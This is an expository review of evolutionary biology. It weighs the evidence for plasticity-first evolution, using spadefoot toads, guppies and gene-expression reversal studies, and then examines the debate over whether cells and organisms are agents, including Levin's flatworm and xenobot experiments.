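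In the Baldwin effect, plasticity helps a population survive in a new environment, which gives selection more time to act on heritable variation. The claim is modest because the plastic response only has to keep enough individuals alive. Even so, *Beyond Resistance*, a review of how bacteria respond to antibiotics and other stresses, describes the effect as a theoretical framework and not a universally established mechanism.

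The British biologist Conrad Waddington showed in 1953 that assimilation could happen in a laboratory. He exposed fruit-fly pupae to heat, and some grew into flies that lacked a small cross-vein in their wings. He bred from those flies and repeated the treatment in each generation. The share of flies that responded to heat rose, and after about fourteen generations a few flies lacked the vein without having been heated.

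Ordinary selection explains this result, although it can look like the inheritance of an acquired trait. The heat made genetic differences between the flies visible, and Waddington selected on them. Suppose that a fly's alleles give it a score, that heat adds 30, and that any fly above 100 loses the vein. If scores in the original population range from 50 to 90, every unheated fly has the vein, while heated flies that started above 70 lose it. Breeding only from those flies raises the average score. Eventually some offspring inherit enough of the relevant alleles to pass 100 without heat.

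But Waddington chose which flies would breed, and a missing vein was of no use to the fly. His experiment showed that assimilation can happen, but not that it has produced adaptations in nature.

In *Developmental Plasticity and Evolution* (2003), Mary Jane West-Eberhard made the much larger claim that genes are "followers, not leaders, in adaptive evolution", and that development, not selection, is the first-order cause of design. One of her examples was a goat born without usable forelegs that learned to walk on its hind legs. Its bones and muscles developed differently as a result, without any mutation for walking upright.

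She also argued that new environments are likely to be a better source of new traits than mutations. A mutation first appears in one individual, whereas a change of environment can affect a whole population at once, so selection can act on the new trait in many genetic backgrounds. Because an induced trait appears in the environment that triggers it, it is also more likely to be selected consistently. And a new environment can expose cryptic genetic variation that has accumulated over generations.

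These arguments persuaded many biologists that the process was plausible, and the book gave many examples, but it was much less clear what would count against the theory. In *Phenotypic plasticity & the Origins of novelty*, Nicholas Levis recalls that the argument was compelling but that explicit predictions were hard to find in the book's 800 pages. Levis collected all the book's specific predictions for a class project in the first year of a doctorate, and that project became the basis of the 2016 paper with David Pfennig, Levis's adviser.

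### The four criteria

The best evidence would come from watching the whole sequence happen, but most of the adaptations that interest biologists evolved long ago. Levis and Pfennig therefore recommend comparing living populations that have the new trait with closely related ones that lack it and can stand in for the ancestor. Researchers raise families from both kinds of population in both the old and new environments, and look for four things.

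| Criterion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1. The ancestor could produce the trait plastically | The stand-in develops something like the trait, perhaps a weaker form, in the new environment |
| 2. The new environment exposes cryptic genetic variation | The trait varies more, or is more heritable, when the stand-in grows up in the new environment |
| 3. The trait's regulation or form has evolved | The reaction norm has a different slope or height in the populations that have the trait |
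| 4. Selection has refined the trait | Those populations produce a better version, for example one that works better or has fewer side effects |

Meeting one criterion is not enough to show that evolution was plasticity-first. Drift or mutation can also change how plastic a trait is, so Levis and Pfennig consider the fourth criterion essential for ruling out explanations that do not involve selection. They consider the second the least important.

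They also list 21 examples from nature that met at least two criteria. All of them met the first criterion, and all but two met the third. Only freshwater sticklebacks and the spadefoot toads that Pfennig's laboratory studies clearly met all four criteria.

The Mexican tetra, a fish with eyeless populations in caves, may also have met all four criteria. Cave water contains few dissolved salts, and when researchers raised surface fish in similar water, their eyes varied in size more than usual. Partly disabling HSP90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, had a similar effect. The researchers then bred from the treated fish with the smallest eyes and found small eyes among untreated descendants two generations later. This resembles Waddington's result, but in a trait that has evolved in the wild. The evidence is weakest for the fourth criterion. Cavefish find food in the dark better than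 surface fish do, but this could be due to their sense of smell, which new mutations could have improved.

### The spadefoot toads

Tadpoles of the North American genus *Spea* normally develop into omnivores, which eat mostly detritus. If a young tadpole eats shrimp or other tadpoles, it may become a carnivore, with large jaw muscles, notched mouthparts and a short gut. Only *Spea* produces this form, so species of the related genus *Scaphiopus*, whose tadpoles are all omnivores, can represent *Spea*'s ancestor.

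In earlier work, researchers found that a shrimp diet made gut length more variable in *Scaphiopus couchii*, with some guts longer than usual and others shorter. Two *Spea* species consistently grew shorter guts on shrimp. The diet also raised the heritability of size, development and gut length in *S. couchii*, as the second criterion requires.

Levis, Andrew Isdaner and Pfennig published a fuller test in 2018, in three parts:

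- They fed shrimp to tadpoles of a different stand-in, the eastern spadefoot *Scaphiopus holbrookii*, and measured changes in body form and gene expression. The changes broadly resembled those in *Spea*, but they were much smaller, and some features did not change in the expected direction.
- They ran a similar experiment on *Spea multiplicata*. Its mouth and gut changed in a coordinated way, and it grew equally well on shrimp and detritus.
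- They examined tadpoles caught in the wild. The more carnivore-like individuals made more of an enzyme that digests protein, and less of two enzymes that digest fat and starch. Lineages that produced carnivores more often also produced more exaggerated ones.

They also discovered a hard spike on the palate of *Spea* carnivores. Changing the tadpoles' diet did not induce it, so Levis suspects it came from new mutations. So even in the best-studied case, plasticity probably explains how the trait began but not all of its features.

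The evidence that plasticity came first has gaps. *S. couchii* may have become a strict omnivore only after *Spea* tadpoles began competing with or eating it, in which case it does not resemble the ancestor. A short gut is also a common response to eating meat, as Levis and Pfennig (2020) point out in *Plasticity-led evolution*, so finding it in a relative of *Spea* is not very surprising. Levis concedes that the link between how often a lineage produces carnivores and how exaggerated they are is arguably expected from natural selection in general.

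Spadefoots' speed of development is a second possible case. Some European relatives spend more than 180 days as tadpoles and adjust this period to how long the pond lasts. Some North American species, which breed in short-lived desert pools, can finish in under eight days and adjust much less. Reconstructions of the common ancestor suggest it resembled the European species. This pattern fits assimilation, but when Levis and Pfennig reviewed it in 2018, nobody had explicitly tested whether short-lived ponds expose cryptic variation.

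### Guppies that changed in the wrong direction

Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues (2015), in *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature*, studied plasticity at the start of an adaptation in Trinidadian guppies. The researchers had taken guppies from a stream with pike cichlids, which eat guppies, and moved 38 pregnant females and 38 males into each of two streams without cichlids. A year later, after three or four generations, they collected fish from all three streams and from a fourth where guppies had long lived without cichlids.

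They bred the fish in the laboratory for two generations to remove direct effects of the wild environment. Then they split each family between two sets of tanks. In only one set, the water flowed past a cichlid that ate two guppies a day, so the young fish there could smell the danger. Differences between siblings in the two sets showed plasticity, and differences between populations raised in the same conditions showed evolution.

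The team measured gene activity in the brains of males using 37,493 RNA transcripts. For 135 of these, activity had evolved in the same direction in both transplanted populations and in the long-established one. The researchers then looked at how the original population responded when they removed the smell of predators. This plastic change was in the opposite direction to the evolved change for 120 of the 135 transcripts (89%) and negligible for the other 15.

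Ghalambor and colleagues concluded that plasticity had sped up evolution by making the fish worse suited to their new environment, which strengthened selection, although they had not measured the strength of selection directly. Plasticity is important in this account, but its role is nearly the opposite of the one it has in the plasticity-first sequence.

Two groups of critics offered simpler explanations in 2018. Van Gestel and Weissing (2018), in *Is plasticity caused by single genes?*, suggested that one hormone could produce the whole pattern. In their model, the hormone level is 0 when predators are present. When predators are absent, it is 1.6 in the original fish and 1.3 in the transplanted fish. Each gene's activity depends on the hormone level multiplied by a positive or negative number. If the number is 1, the plastic change is +1.6 and the evolved change is 1.3 − 1.6, or −0.3.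 If it is −1, the changes are −1.6 and +0.3. Apart from random noise, every gene therefore appears to evolve in the opposite direction to its plastic change, even though only the hormone level without predators has changed, and that might have happened by chance.

Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer (2018) argued in *Contesting the evidence for non-adaptive plasticity* that the pattern could be a statistical artefact. If a gene's true activity is 10 in every group, but the original fish raised without predators happen to measure 12, their plastic change appears to be +2, and the transplanted fish appear to have evolved by −2 compared with them. The same error enters both calculations with opposite signs, so chance alone produces a negative correlation.

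Ghalambor and colleagues had foreseen the second problem and compared their results with shuffled data, in which the correlation was much weaker. They replied that only 26 of the 400 combinations of settings in the critics' simulations reproduced all four features of the real data. That count is not a probability, because it depends on which settings the critics tried, but it shows that drift does not easily produce the same result. Hoke, Hughes and colleagues (2018) answered the hormone model in *Untangling the role of selection and drift in population divergence*. They found that many of the transcripts were uncorrelated with each other and that the transcripts were spread over eight groups of genes that vary together. (They count 94 transcripts, against 135 in the original paper.) This is strong evidence against a single cause, but it still leaves far fewer independent changes than 135,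 so the 89% figure exaggerates how many separate times evolution reversed plasticity.

### Reversal in 42 of 44 adaptations

Ho and Zhang (2018), in *Evolutionary adaptations to new environments generally reverse plastic phenotypic changes*, asked whether the guppies were typical. They reanalysed 44 cases of adaptation in bacteria, yeast and guppies, using the activity of each gene at three points: in the old environment, soon after the move to the new one, and after adaptation. The change between the first two points is plastic, and the change between the last two is mainly genetic. Ho and Zhang counted only genes for which both changes exceeded 20% of the original activity. Evolution had reinforced the plasticity if the two changes were in the same direction, and reversed it if they were in opposite directions.

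Reversal was more common in 42 of the 44 cases. Ho and Zhang also simulated the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* as it adapted from glucose to 50 other foods. On average, evolution reversed the plastic change in about 30% of the chemical reactions and reinforced it in 1%.

They attribute this to stress. A sudden change of environment disrupts an organism's physiology, and adaptation largely restores it. Suppose a gene's activity rises from 100 to 160 when the environment changes, then ends at 110 after adaptation. The plastic change of 60 is greater than the total change of 10, so evolution had to reverse some of it. In the experiments, the plastic change exceeded the total change in about half the genes. If the other half were equally likely to show reversal or reinforcement, there would be three reversals for every reinforcement overall.

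A reversal can also follow a helpful plastic response. If activity goes from 100 to 160 and ends at 140, plasticity overshot but still brought activity closer to its final level. Ho and Zhang checked for this and found that plasticity hindered evolution more often than it helped in 32 of the 44 cases. Their measure has the same weakness as the guppy study, because activity just after the move is used to calculate both the plastic change and the evolutionary change, with opposite signs. In 2019 they reported that reversal was still more common after they corrected for this.

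These results are a serious problem for the view that plasticity generally moves organisms towards the new optimum, but a much smaller one for the plasticity-first sequence, in which selection discards most induced variants and keeps the few that work. Many of the reversed genes ended up near their original activity, whereas the hypothesis is about traits that end up different. When Ho and Zhang looked only at such traits, reversal was more common in 33 of the 44 experimental cases, but the simulations showed no clear tendency either way. They state that their data cannot test genetic accommodation or assimilation, and accept that plasticity may be necessary for survival in a new environment, which is all that the Baldwin effect requires.

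### Why meeting the criteria is not enough

In *Underdetermination and evidence in the developmental plasticity debate*, the philosopher Karen Kovaka (2016) argues that the most popular ways of studying the plasticity-first hypothesis can neither confirm nor disconfirm it. The hypothesis is underdetermined, meaning the evidence fits it and its rivals equally well. Biologists need to work out what distinctive traces a plasticity-first history would leave, and Kovaka considers experimental evolution and formal models the best tools for this.

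None of the criteria is a discriminating prediction, one that would come out differently if the rival account were true. The spadefoots show why. In one possible history, the ancestors of *Spea* began to eat shrimp, their guts became shorter in response, and selection improved the response. In another, the ancestors had the same plastic response, but the carnivore evolved from mutations that would have spread without it. In both histories, a living relative may grow a shorter gut on shrimp, the reaction norm changes, and selection refines the carnivore. Finding cryptic variation shows that selection could have acted on it, but doesn't show that it did.

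Uller, Milocco and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty years on from Developmental Plasticity and Evolution*, accept this criticism and explain why the problem is so common. Evolution can only select among the forms that development produces, and mutations and environments often push development in similar directions. Plants that have adapted to a place often resemble what their ancestors would have become if transplanted there. Plasticity-first evolution predicts this resemblance, but a series of mutations could also have produced it.

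They propose asking whether plasticity changed the outcome. Convincing evidence would show that a population evolved a different adaptation, or took a different route, because of its plastic response. One way to look for this is to find similar populations that respond differently to the same environmental change and see whether they evolve different adaptations. Another is to run evolution experiments in the laboratory, where researchers can control both the organisms and the selection.

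Uller and colleagues also think the focus on cryptic variation is a mistake. Extra variation may only help a population reach the same adaptation faster. A plastic response can lead the population towards a different adaptation, even if variation decreases.

Their test is better than the four criteria, but it is much harder to carry out, because researchers often cannot establish how plastic an extinct ancestor was. The criteria are still useful for ruling cases out. *Testing for Functional Adaptation in a Genital Bone* found that mating caused little change in the penis bone of five rodent species, and concluded that differences in the bone between species probably did not begin as plastic responses to mechanical stress during mating.

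### Recent evidence

Most recent tests still measure gene activity. Studies published in 2023 and 2024 mainly found reversal. They include *Genetic assimilation of ancestral plasticity during parallel adaptation to zinc contamination* (on a wildflower that colonised old mines), *Gene expression plasticity followed by genetic change during colonization* (on tree sparrows at high elevation) and *Evolutionary adaptations generally reverse phenotypic plasticity to restore ancestral phenotypes* (on Tibetan cattle).

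The most favourable recent result comes from *Plastic responses to past environments shape adaptation to novel selection pressures* (2025), which compares two coastal plant populations with two that had adapted to mines. The researchers exposed plants to zinc, the new stress, and to salt, which the coastal ancestors had long faced. They could link three-quarters of the fixed differences in gene activity to the ancestors' responses to zinc or salt. Earlier studies that tested only the new stress would have missed any contribution from salt. But the experiment used only three individuals from each population, and Kovaka considers links between ancestral responses and evolved differences inconclusive evidence.

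*Evolved and Plastic Gene Expression in Adaptation of a Specialist Fly* (2025) examined a fly that had moved to a new host plant. Three groups of genes were plastic only in the ancestral type, and none were plastic only in the new one. This broadly fits assimilation, but most of the genes had no obvious use in digesting the new plant, so the loss of plasticity may not have been adaptive.

Better-understood cases are rare, but one is the snowshoe hare. These hares usually turn white in winter, but some populations in milder parts of North America stay brown all year. According to *Plasticity-first evolution via CYP405 loss shaped chemical defenses in butterflies*, these populations lost the ability to change because of an allele acquired by interbreeding with black-tailed jackrabbits. Biologists can thus identify the genetic change behind the assimilation. But the hares already had both coats,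 so the case shows how a population can lose plasticity, not how a new trait begins.

*Evolution of Plasticity in Response to Ethanol Between Recently Separated Populations*, a 2026 study of fruit flies, states that the evolution of adaptive plasticity by genetic accommodation is sound in theory but has little empirical support.

### An absorbed mechanism of unknown importance

Biologists have absorbed the plasticity-first mechanism into standard evolutionary theory. They can accept that an induced trait sometimes becomes fixed because this happens through selection on genetic variation, which the theory already covers. Uller and colleagues regret this outcome. They think most research on the subject has left out West-Eberhard's main point, that development is itself a source of adaptation.

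That larger claim has not displaced the standard view. *Evolving a Field* objects that the best explanation of adaptive plasticity is earlier selection, so an appeal to plasticity relies even more on selection. Uller and colleagues answer that earlier selection does not fully determine how an organism will respond to conditions its ancestors never met. This is true, and the two-legged goat is a good example. But to justify rebuilding evolutionary theory, they would need to show that such responses have regularly changed which adaptations evolved, and nobody has yet shown this.

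Biologists have not resolved how often plasticity comes first. Kovaka and Novick (2024), in *Relative Frequency Controversies*, discuss disputes like this one, over how common or important a process is. No single experiment or example can settle such a dispute. Biologists would need many cases, chosen without regard to their likely outcome, and a test that can distinguish the two histories in each case.

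## Cells and organisms as agents: accounts centred on cognition

The plasticity-first hypothesis gives biologists a sequence of events to look for, but it is much less clear what evidence would show whether an organism is an agent. Biological agency is the disputed idea that all organisms, with or without nervous systems, direct their own activity toward goals. Some of its supporters want to replace standard evolutionary theory and others accept it, so an argument that refutes one supporter's position may not affect the others.

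James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticized the idea in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025). Distinguishing the main versions of the idea makes it easier to judge their critique and the replies.

### Four versions of agency

| Version | Central claim | Proponents | Conflict with standard evolutionary theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | Genes and organisms behave as if they had goals | Richard Dawkins and many other evolutionary biologists | None |
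| Evolved property | Organisms really do pursue goals, because of mechanisms that evolved | Philip Ball, Kevin Mitchell, Henry Potter | Not necessarily any |
| Gap-filler | Agency explains facts about development, inheritance and new traits that gene-focused research does not | Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek, Denis Walsh | They want to broaden the theory |
| Driver of evolution | Cells sense, decide and change their own genomes, and selection is secondary | James Shapiro, Arthur Reber, William Miller, Denis Noble | Direct |

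The metaphor of purpose is useful mainly because it is short. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that a full account of the heart would fill a book on fluid flow, muscle and nerves, but it is often enough to know that the heart is for pumping blood. The metaphor can also suggest hypotheses. But people may take it literally or stop looking for details. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, and so overlooked that the workers collectively control her.

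Supporters of the second version think agency is real and biologists can explain it. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, list eight features of an agent. An agent keeps itself physically distinct from its surroundings, persists, starts activity from within and works as an integrated whole. The laws of physics must not fully determine its next state, and the patterns that guide its behaviour must not depend on one exact arrangement of molecules. Those patterns must have gained meaning through its history, and the meaning must concern the whole organism rather than its parts. Potter and Mitchell treat these features as matters of degree, so a bacterium can be less of an agent than a dog.

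These accounts do not require a new theory of evolution. *Biological Agency* (2023), a review that the science writer Philip Ball wrote for the John Templeton Foundation, a major funder of this research, concludes that they need not threaten the Modern Synthesis.

In the third version, which makes a larger claim, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh argued in 2022 that agency helps explain how organisms develop their traits, what they inherit and where new traits come from. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own maintenance and functioning by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. *Explanatory gaps in evolutionary theory* connects their argument to the campaign for the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis. The fourth version goes further and treats the cell's cognition as a source of evolutionary change.

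### How to identify a goal

DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two sources of goal-directed behaviour. One is natural selection: a bacterium swims towards food because its ancestors left more descendants when they did so. The other is a mind that can represent a goal, which people and perhaps a few other animals have. A footballer can want to win a match even if winning has no effect on reproduction, and can tell a researcher about that goal. They argue that a third kind of goal, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, would have nothing left to explain.

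Their main reason is that researchers cannot identify such a goal apart from the outcome. Suppose a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, and somebody explains this by saying that becoming muscle was its goal. By the same reasoning, if a second stem cell failed to develop and died, its goal would have been death. A researcher who infers the goal from what the cell did cannot use the goal to explain what it did.

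Some philosophers try to avoid this circle by describing how goal-directed systems behave. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses the example of a dung beetle leaving a pile of dung to escape competition from other beetles. The beetle is persistent because it gets away even when obstacles temporarily force it back. It is also "plastic" (in a different sense from phenotypic plasticity) because it gets away wherever it starts. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that animals also move towards death from many starting points and despite many interruptions, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Objects with mass also reliably return to the ground. The behavioural test therefore needs a way to distinguish goals from other reliable outcomes, and natural selection provides one way to do this.

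Selection can explain even behaviour that defeats its purpose. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. The eggs die, but the insects' ancestors did well by laying on shiny horizontal surfaces. Conversely, behaviour that looks like a malfunction may be adaptive. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they become ill and die soon after the breeding season, and the only way to find out whether this is adaptive is to count their offspring.

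This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that organisms' goals are independent of selection. It has little force against Ball, Potter and Mitchell, who agree that evolution gave organisms their goals. It also has a gap, because an engineer can find the setting inside a thermostat, change it, and predict the new room temperature without knowing why anybody built the device. If biologists found a similar setting inside an organism, they could identify the organism's target before seeing the outcome. DiFrisco and Gawne allow for this when they ask that goals be linked to some detectable feature other than behaviour, though they doubt that anyone can make that link without appealing to selection.

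### Wound healing and the lactose switch

Supporters of agency often say that mechanisms cannot fully explain organisms because the same part behaves differently in different contexts. They conclude that biologists must explain the part's behaviour by what the whole system is doing. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that biologists can include more of the context in the mechanism. For example, stem cells with the same genes become different cell types in different tissues because each tissue sends them different signals.

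Biologists also do not need agency to explain how larger things affect smaller ones. In a neuron, the voltage across the cell's membrane opens and closes protein channels, which let through charged particles that change the voltage. Researchers worked out this two-way influence by changing one variable and measuring another, without treating the voltage as an agent.

Wound healing illustrates an advantage of this approach over an appeal to agency. After an injury, cells detect the damage, the blood clots, and the tissue becomes inflamed. Cells then multiply, new skin grows across the gap, and the body remodels the repaired tissue. Many signalling molecules control the timing of these stages through positive and negative feedback. Researchers can block one signal and see whether the wound still closes. No comparable experiment removes the body's "goal of healing" and leaves everything else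 in place. Citing the goal also doesn't help predict when healing will fail, or when a similar process will produce a tumour.

The second example looks like a choice. The bacterium *E. coli* prefers glucose but can also live on lactose. A cluster of genes called the lac operon encodes the proteins that import and digest lactose. A repressor protein usually binds the DNA and keeps these genes off. Lactose in the cell causes the repressor to release the DNA, and a second protein increases the genes' activity when glucose is scarce. One of the proteins they encode, permease, brings in more lactose, which keeps the repressor off the DNA.

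This feedback can give the cell two stable states. In a simplified model, a growing cell loses half of its permease each generation. It makes 1 new unit if the genes are off and 10 if they are on, so it settles at 2 units in the first case and 20 in the second. Let the lactose inside the cell equal the lactose outside multiplied by the amount of permease, and let the genes switch on when the result is above 20. If the lactose outside is 5, then:

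- a cell with the genes off has 5 × 2 = 10 inside, so the genes stay off;
- a cell with the genes on has 5 × 20 = 100 inside, so the genes stay on.

Two genetically identical cells in the same liquid can therefore behave differently because of their past. Experiments with real *E. coli* and a chemical that resembles lactose have found the same dependence on history. The model predicts that the first cell will switch above 10 and the second below 1. Anyone may call the switch a decision, but the word adds nothing to that prediction.

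DiFrisco and Gawne add that some non-living systems, such as the rolling currents in a heated liquid, also have several stable states. If switching between states is enough for agency, these currents are agents. Supporters who rely on flexible behaviour alone cannot avoid this conclusion, but Potter and Mitchell can, because they also require a history that gives the states a meaning for the system's survival.

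### Can a whole organism be a cause?

Their third argument is that no experiment can change a whole organism while leaving its parts alone, so none can show that the whole, rather than its parts, is the cause. Researchers can remove a protein from a yeast cell, or change the cell's temperature or acidity, but each of these changes a part or a property of the cell. To act on the cell as a whole, they would have to do something like move, squeeze or destroy it, which affects nearly everything at once.

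This argument applies to Potter and Mitchell as well as Sultan's group. Potter and Mitchell discuss how bacteria swim towards food. Biologists know the pathway that connects the receptor for the food to the motor that turns the bacterium's tail. But the cell's metabolic state also affects its response to the same chemical, so Potter and Mitchell deny that the pathway alone causes the movement. They are right about that, but researchers discover the effect of metabolism by changing metabolism, which is again one aspect of the cell. The evidence shows that the movement depends on more parts than the pathway, but not that the whole bacterium adds a further cause.

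Another of their arguments is stronger. Suppose that a neuron fires when at least 10 of its 100 inputs are active within a short time. If exactly 10 are active, replacing them with a different 10 makes no difference, but removing one stops the neuron from firing. The number of active inputs therefore explains the firing better than a list of which inputs were active, and experiments can test this. DiFrisco and Gawne do not object to causes of this kind, since membrane voltage is one of them. They still dispute whether enough such causes, organised around survival, amount to an agent.

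### Ball's reply

Ball's main complaint in *A response to 'Biological agency'* is that DiFrisco and Gawne made a category error by treating agency as a rival to mechanism and selection, when it is a phenomenon for mechanism and selection to explain. Chemists can describe photosynthesis as light absorption and the movement of electrons, but that is no reason to deny that photosynthesis occurs.

Ball's main example is a fox chasing a hare. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares in general, but it does not predict whether this fox, which has eaten recently and has cubs to look after, will chase this hare, or which way the hare will turn. A theory of agency would explain how animals combine such information and choose between conflicting goals. Ball hopes it would also apply to much simpler organisms and clarify what a machine would need to have goals of its own.

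Ball agrees with the critics that influences from larger to smaller scales are mechanistic, that some writers have claimed too much for agency, and that the evidence does not justify saying that all organisms act on desires. With these concessions, most of the critique does not apply to the second version, because DiFrisco and Gawne were mainly criticising people who think that mechanism and selection leave agency unexplained.

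But Ball's objection to explanation by selection alone does not apply to DiFrisco and Gawne, who use selection to explain why the fox hunts and mechanisms to explain how it hunts. They can therefore study the turns of a chase as well as anyone can. Ball also compares agency to photosynthesis, but researchers could measure the gases that plants take in and give off long before they understood the chemistry, so they knew which organisms photosynthesised and how fast. Biologists have no comparable measurement of agency and do not even agree on which organisms have it.

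The two sides also disagree about an animation that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which triangles and a circle move around a box. Most viewers describe one shape as bullying or chasing another. DiFrisco and Gawne use the animation to show how readily people see purpose where there is none. Ball replies that viewers are right to detect a purpose and wrong only about its source, since the psychologists designed the movements to suggest one. Both descriptions fit the experiment. DiFrisco and Gawne concede that a human tendency to see agents everywhere does not prove that bacteria aren't agents.

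### Sultan's reply

Ball's Quanta Magazine essay *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports Sultan's view that the critics misunderstood the proposal. Sultan describes agency as a physical outcome of natural processes that involves neither desire nor intention, with "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about it. On this account, the hypothesis that agency is widespread can be tested.

The reply answers the charge that the third version depends on hidden psychology. DiFrisco and Gawne had acknowledged that Sultan's group rejects any parallel with thought, but argued that without the parallel only familiar ideas remain. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh define a goal as a state that a system tends to reach or maintain through "adaptive responses". If "adaptive" means favoured by selection, this definition is standard theory. If it means something else, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh need to say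 how researchers can tell which responses are adaptive.

The philosopher Samir Okasha makes a similar objection in the *Quanta* essay. He calls agency, as many people use the word, "a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity". A plant that grows larger leaves in the shade regulates itself in response to its conditions, but biologists already study this as plasticity. To show that agency explains something more, Sultan's group would need a prediction that distinguishes the two, such as a response that should occur if plants have agency but not if they are merely plastic. Sultan's remarks in the essay do not include one. Until someone supplies it, the third version is a redescription of plasticity and related findings, even if the gaps in gene-focused explanation are real.

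A redescription can still have some value. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of Walsh's 2015 book on agency, recommends the book's organism-centred picture as a corrective for people who think biology is only about genes. That is a reason to teach the picture, but it doesn't give biologists a new experiment to do.

### Attempts to measure agency

DiFrisco and Gawne end by challenging supporters of agency to show what it can do for research that existing explanations cannot do better. Ball, though a supporter, concedes in *Quanta* that agency needs a proper theory that could support a research programme and that "nothing like that really exists". Such a theory would have to explain how organisms set their goals, whether molecules or neurons represent those goals, and how organisms combine different kinds of information to make a decision. In the same essay, Potter suggests that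 the best way forward is to develop measures for different dimensions of agency.

Potter and Mitchell had already listed some candidates. One is causal emergence, which compares how much a system's present state reveals about its next state at different levels of description. Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2013. A researcher sets the system to each possible state equally often and calculates

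EI = average over i of Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

where EI is "effective information", pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and qⱼ is the average probability of ending up in j.

Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to 1, 2 or 3, while state 4 always leads to itself. Each of the first three states gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and the fourth gives 2 bits, so the average is 0.81 bits. If the first three states are grouped as A and the fourth is called B, each always leads to itself, and the average is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarser description has more causal power than the detailed one.

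However, this gain depends on how often the researcher puts the system in each state. In the detailed description, the researcher puts it in one of the first three states three-quarters of the time, but in the coarse description puts it in A only half the time. If A keeps the original three-quarters, the coarse description also gives 0.81 bits and the gain disappears. The calculation would also be the same for a noisy machine, so although causal emergence might help researchers choose a level of description, it cannot show whether a system has goals. Potter and Mitchell argue that no single number can capture agency, so they would agree that causal emergence is not enough on its own.

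Bourrat and Barron offer a simpler test that doesn't require guessing a goal from behaviour. An entity is a candidate for having goals if it could still maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place within its normal environment. If it could do so only in a particular position within something larger, any goals belong to the larger thing.

| Entity | Result of the move | Candidate? |
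|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell does not copy it or repair it | No |
| Organ | It dies unless surgeons reconnect it | No |
| Many types of cell | They survive for a time, and some divide | Yes |
| Most organisms | They survive and reproduce | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | It prospers, as beekeepers who move hives know | Yes |

The test has a clear result in many cases, but the result depends on which environment counts as normal. It tests for self-maintenance, and Bourrat and Barron deliberately leave open whether the candidates actually have goals. They also hold that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything a candidate does.

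Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues discuss how experiments might separate agency from behaviour that evolution has programmed. They consider animal development too complex for this and recommend studying social bacteria, amoebae and cancer cells instead. They leave open how to define and measure the signs of agency.

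In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that a good account of agency must say where agency fits among physical causes and show that some explanations cannot do without it. One organism he discusses is *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that, when repeatedly irritated, may bend away, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract, and finally let go of its support and swim off. This is surprisingly complex behaviour for one cell, and researchers would want to explain it whether or not they called it agency. To show that the explanation needs agency, they would have to rule out that a mechanism with a memory of recent irritation could explain the sequence equally well.

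### Levin's experiments

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, has the best claim to have done experiments inspired by the language of agency. Levin's writing fits mainly with the second version but often moves towards the first. In a 2020 essay, Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett described cells and tissues as agents with agendas, but stressed that such agents need not be conscious or have minds. Elsewhere Levin has defined agency partly by which kind of model works best for predicting and controlling a system, so agency depends partly on what is useful to an observer. Bourrat and Barron call this work a prime example of language that leaves it unclear whether the goals are real or metaphorical.

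The experiments are easier to assess than the cognitive language used to describe them. Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Levin's team cut pieces from the middle of worms and briefly treated the pieces with octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms again in plain water, the middle pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had changed the worms' DNA.

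Most of the other treated worms looked normal, with one head and one tail. But when the researchers cut those worms in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces also grew two heads. The treatment had evidently left a lasting change that did not show in the worms' anatomy. The team linked this change to an altered pattern of voltage across the cells' membranes.

This is the closest thing to the thermostat setting that could answer DiFrisco and Gawne. A worm with one head can carry a physical state that affects how many heads it will grow after a future injury, and researchers can measure and alter the voltages involved before the injury. Levin describes this state as a memory of a target shape, though a critic can call it one of two stable states, as in the lactose switch. The finding and its possible use in medicine are the same under either description.

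Two sets of experiments on frogs also produced results that do not depend on the vocabulary:

- The team gave cells in frog embryos the instructions for making extra ion channels, which changed the cells' voltage. Some embryos grew eyes in unusual places, including the gut and tail. Voltage is therefore among the signals that can start the formation of an eye.
- In tadpoles with misplaced eyes, jaws and other features, the parts moved along unusual paths and often produced a largely normal adult face. If each part moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the misplaced parts would have ended up in the wrong places. Some form of feedback must correct them.

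A tissue that corrects errors may have a target in the same sense as a thermostat, but this does not show that it makes choices or understands a problem. Bourrat and Barron's test also counts against calling most tissues agents, because a piece of tissue usually dies unless it is properly connected to the rest of the body. Planarians are a partial exception, since biologists have successfully rearranged and grafted their tissues.

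Levin and colleagues have also made "xenobots", small clumps of frog cells that swim in a dish. Some push loose cells into piles that become new swimming clumps. No ancestor ever lived as a xenobot, so selection cannot have favoured xenobots that behave this way. This is a harder case for DiFrisco and Gawne than the flatworms, but it doesn't refute them. Frog embryos have skin cells with beating hairs that normally move fluid over the body, and the same hairs will propel a detached clump of cells. Without a history of selection, it is also hard to tell whether piling up cells is a goal or a by-product of swimming.

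Levin can fairly reply that thinking about goals led the team to look for a stored pattern, and Bourrat and Barron agree that the language of goals can generate hypotheses. This is a good reason for other laboratories to try the same approach, but not a reason to accept that tissues are agents.

### Cognition as a driver of evolution

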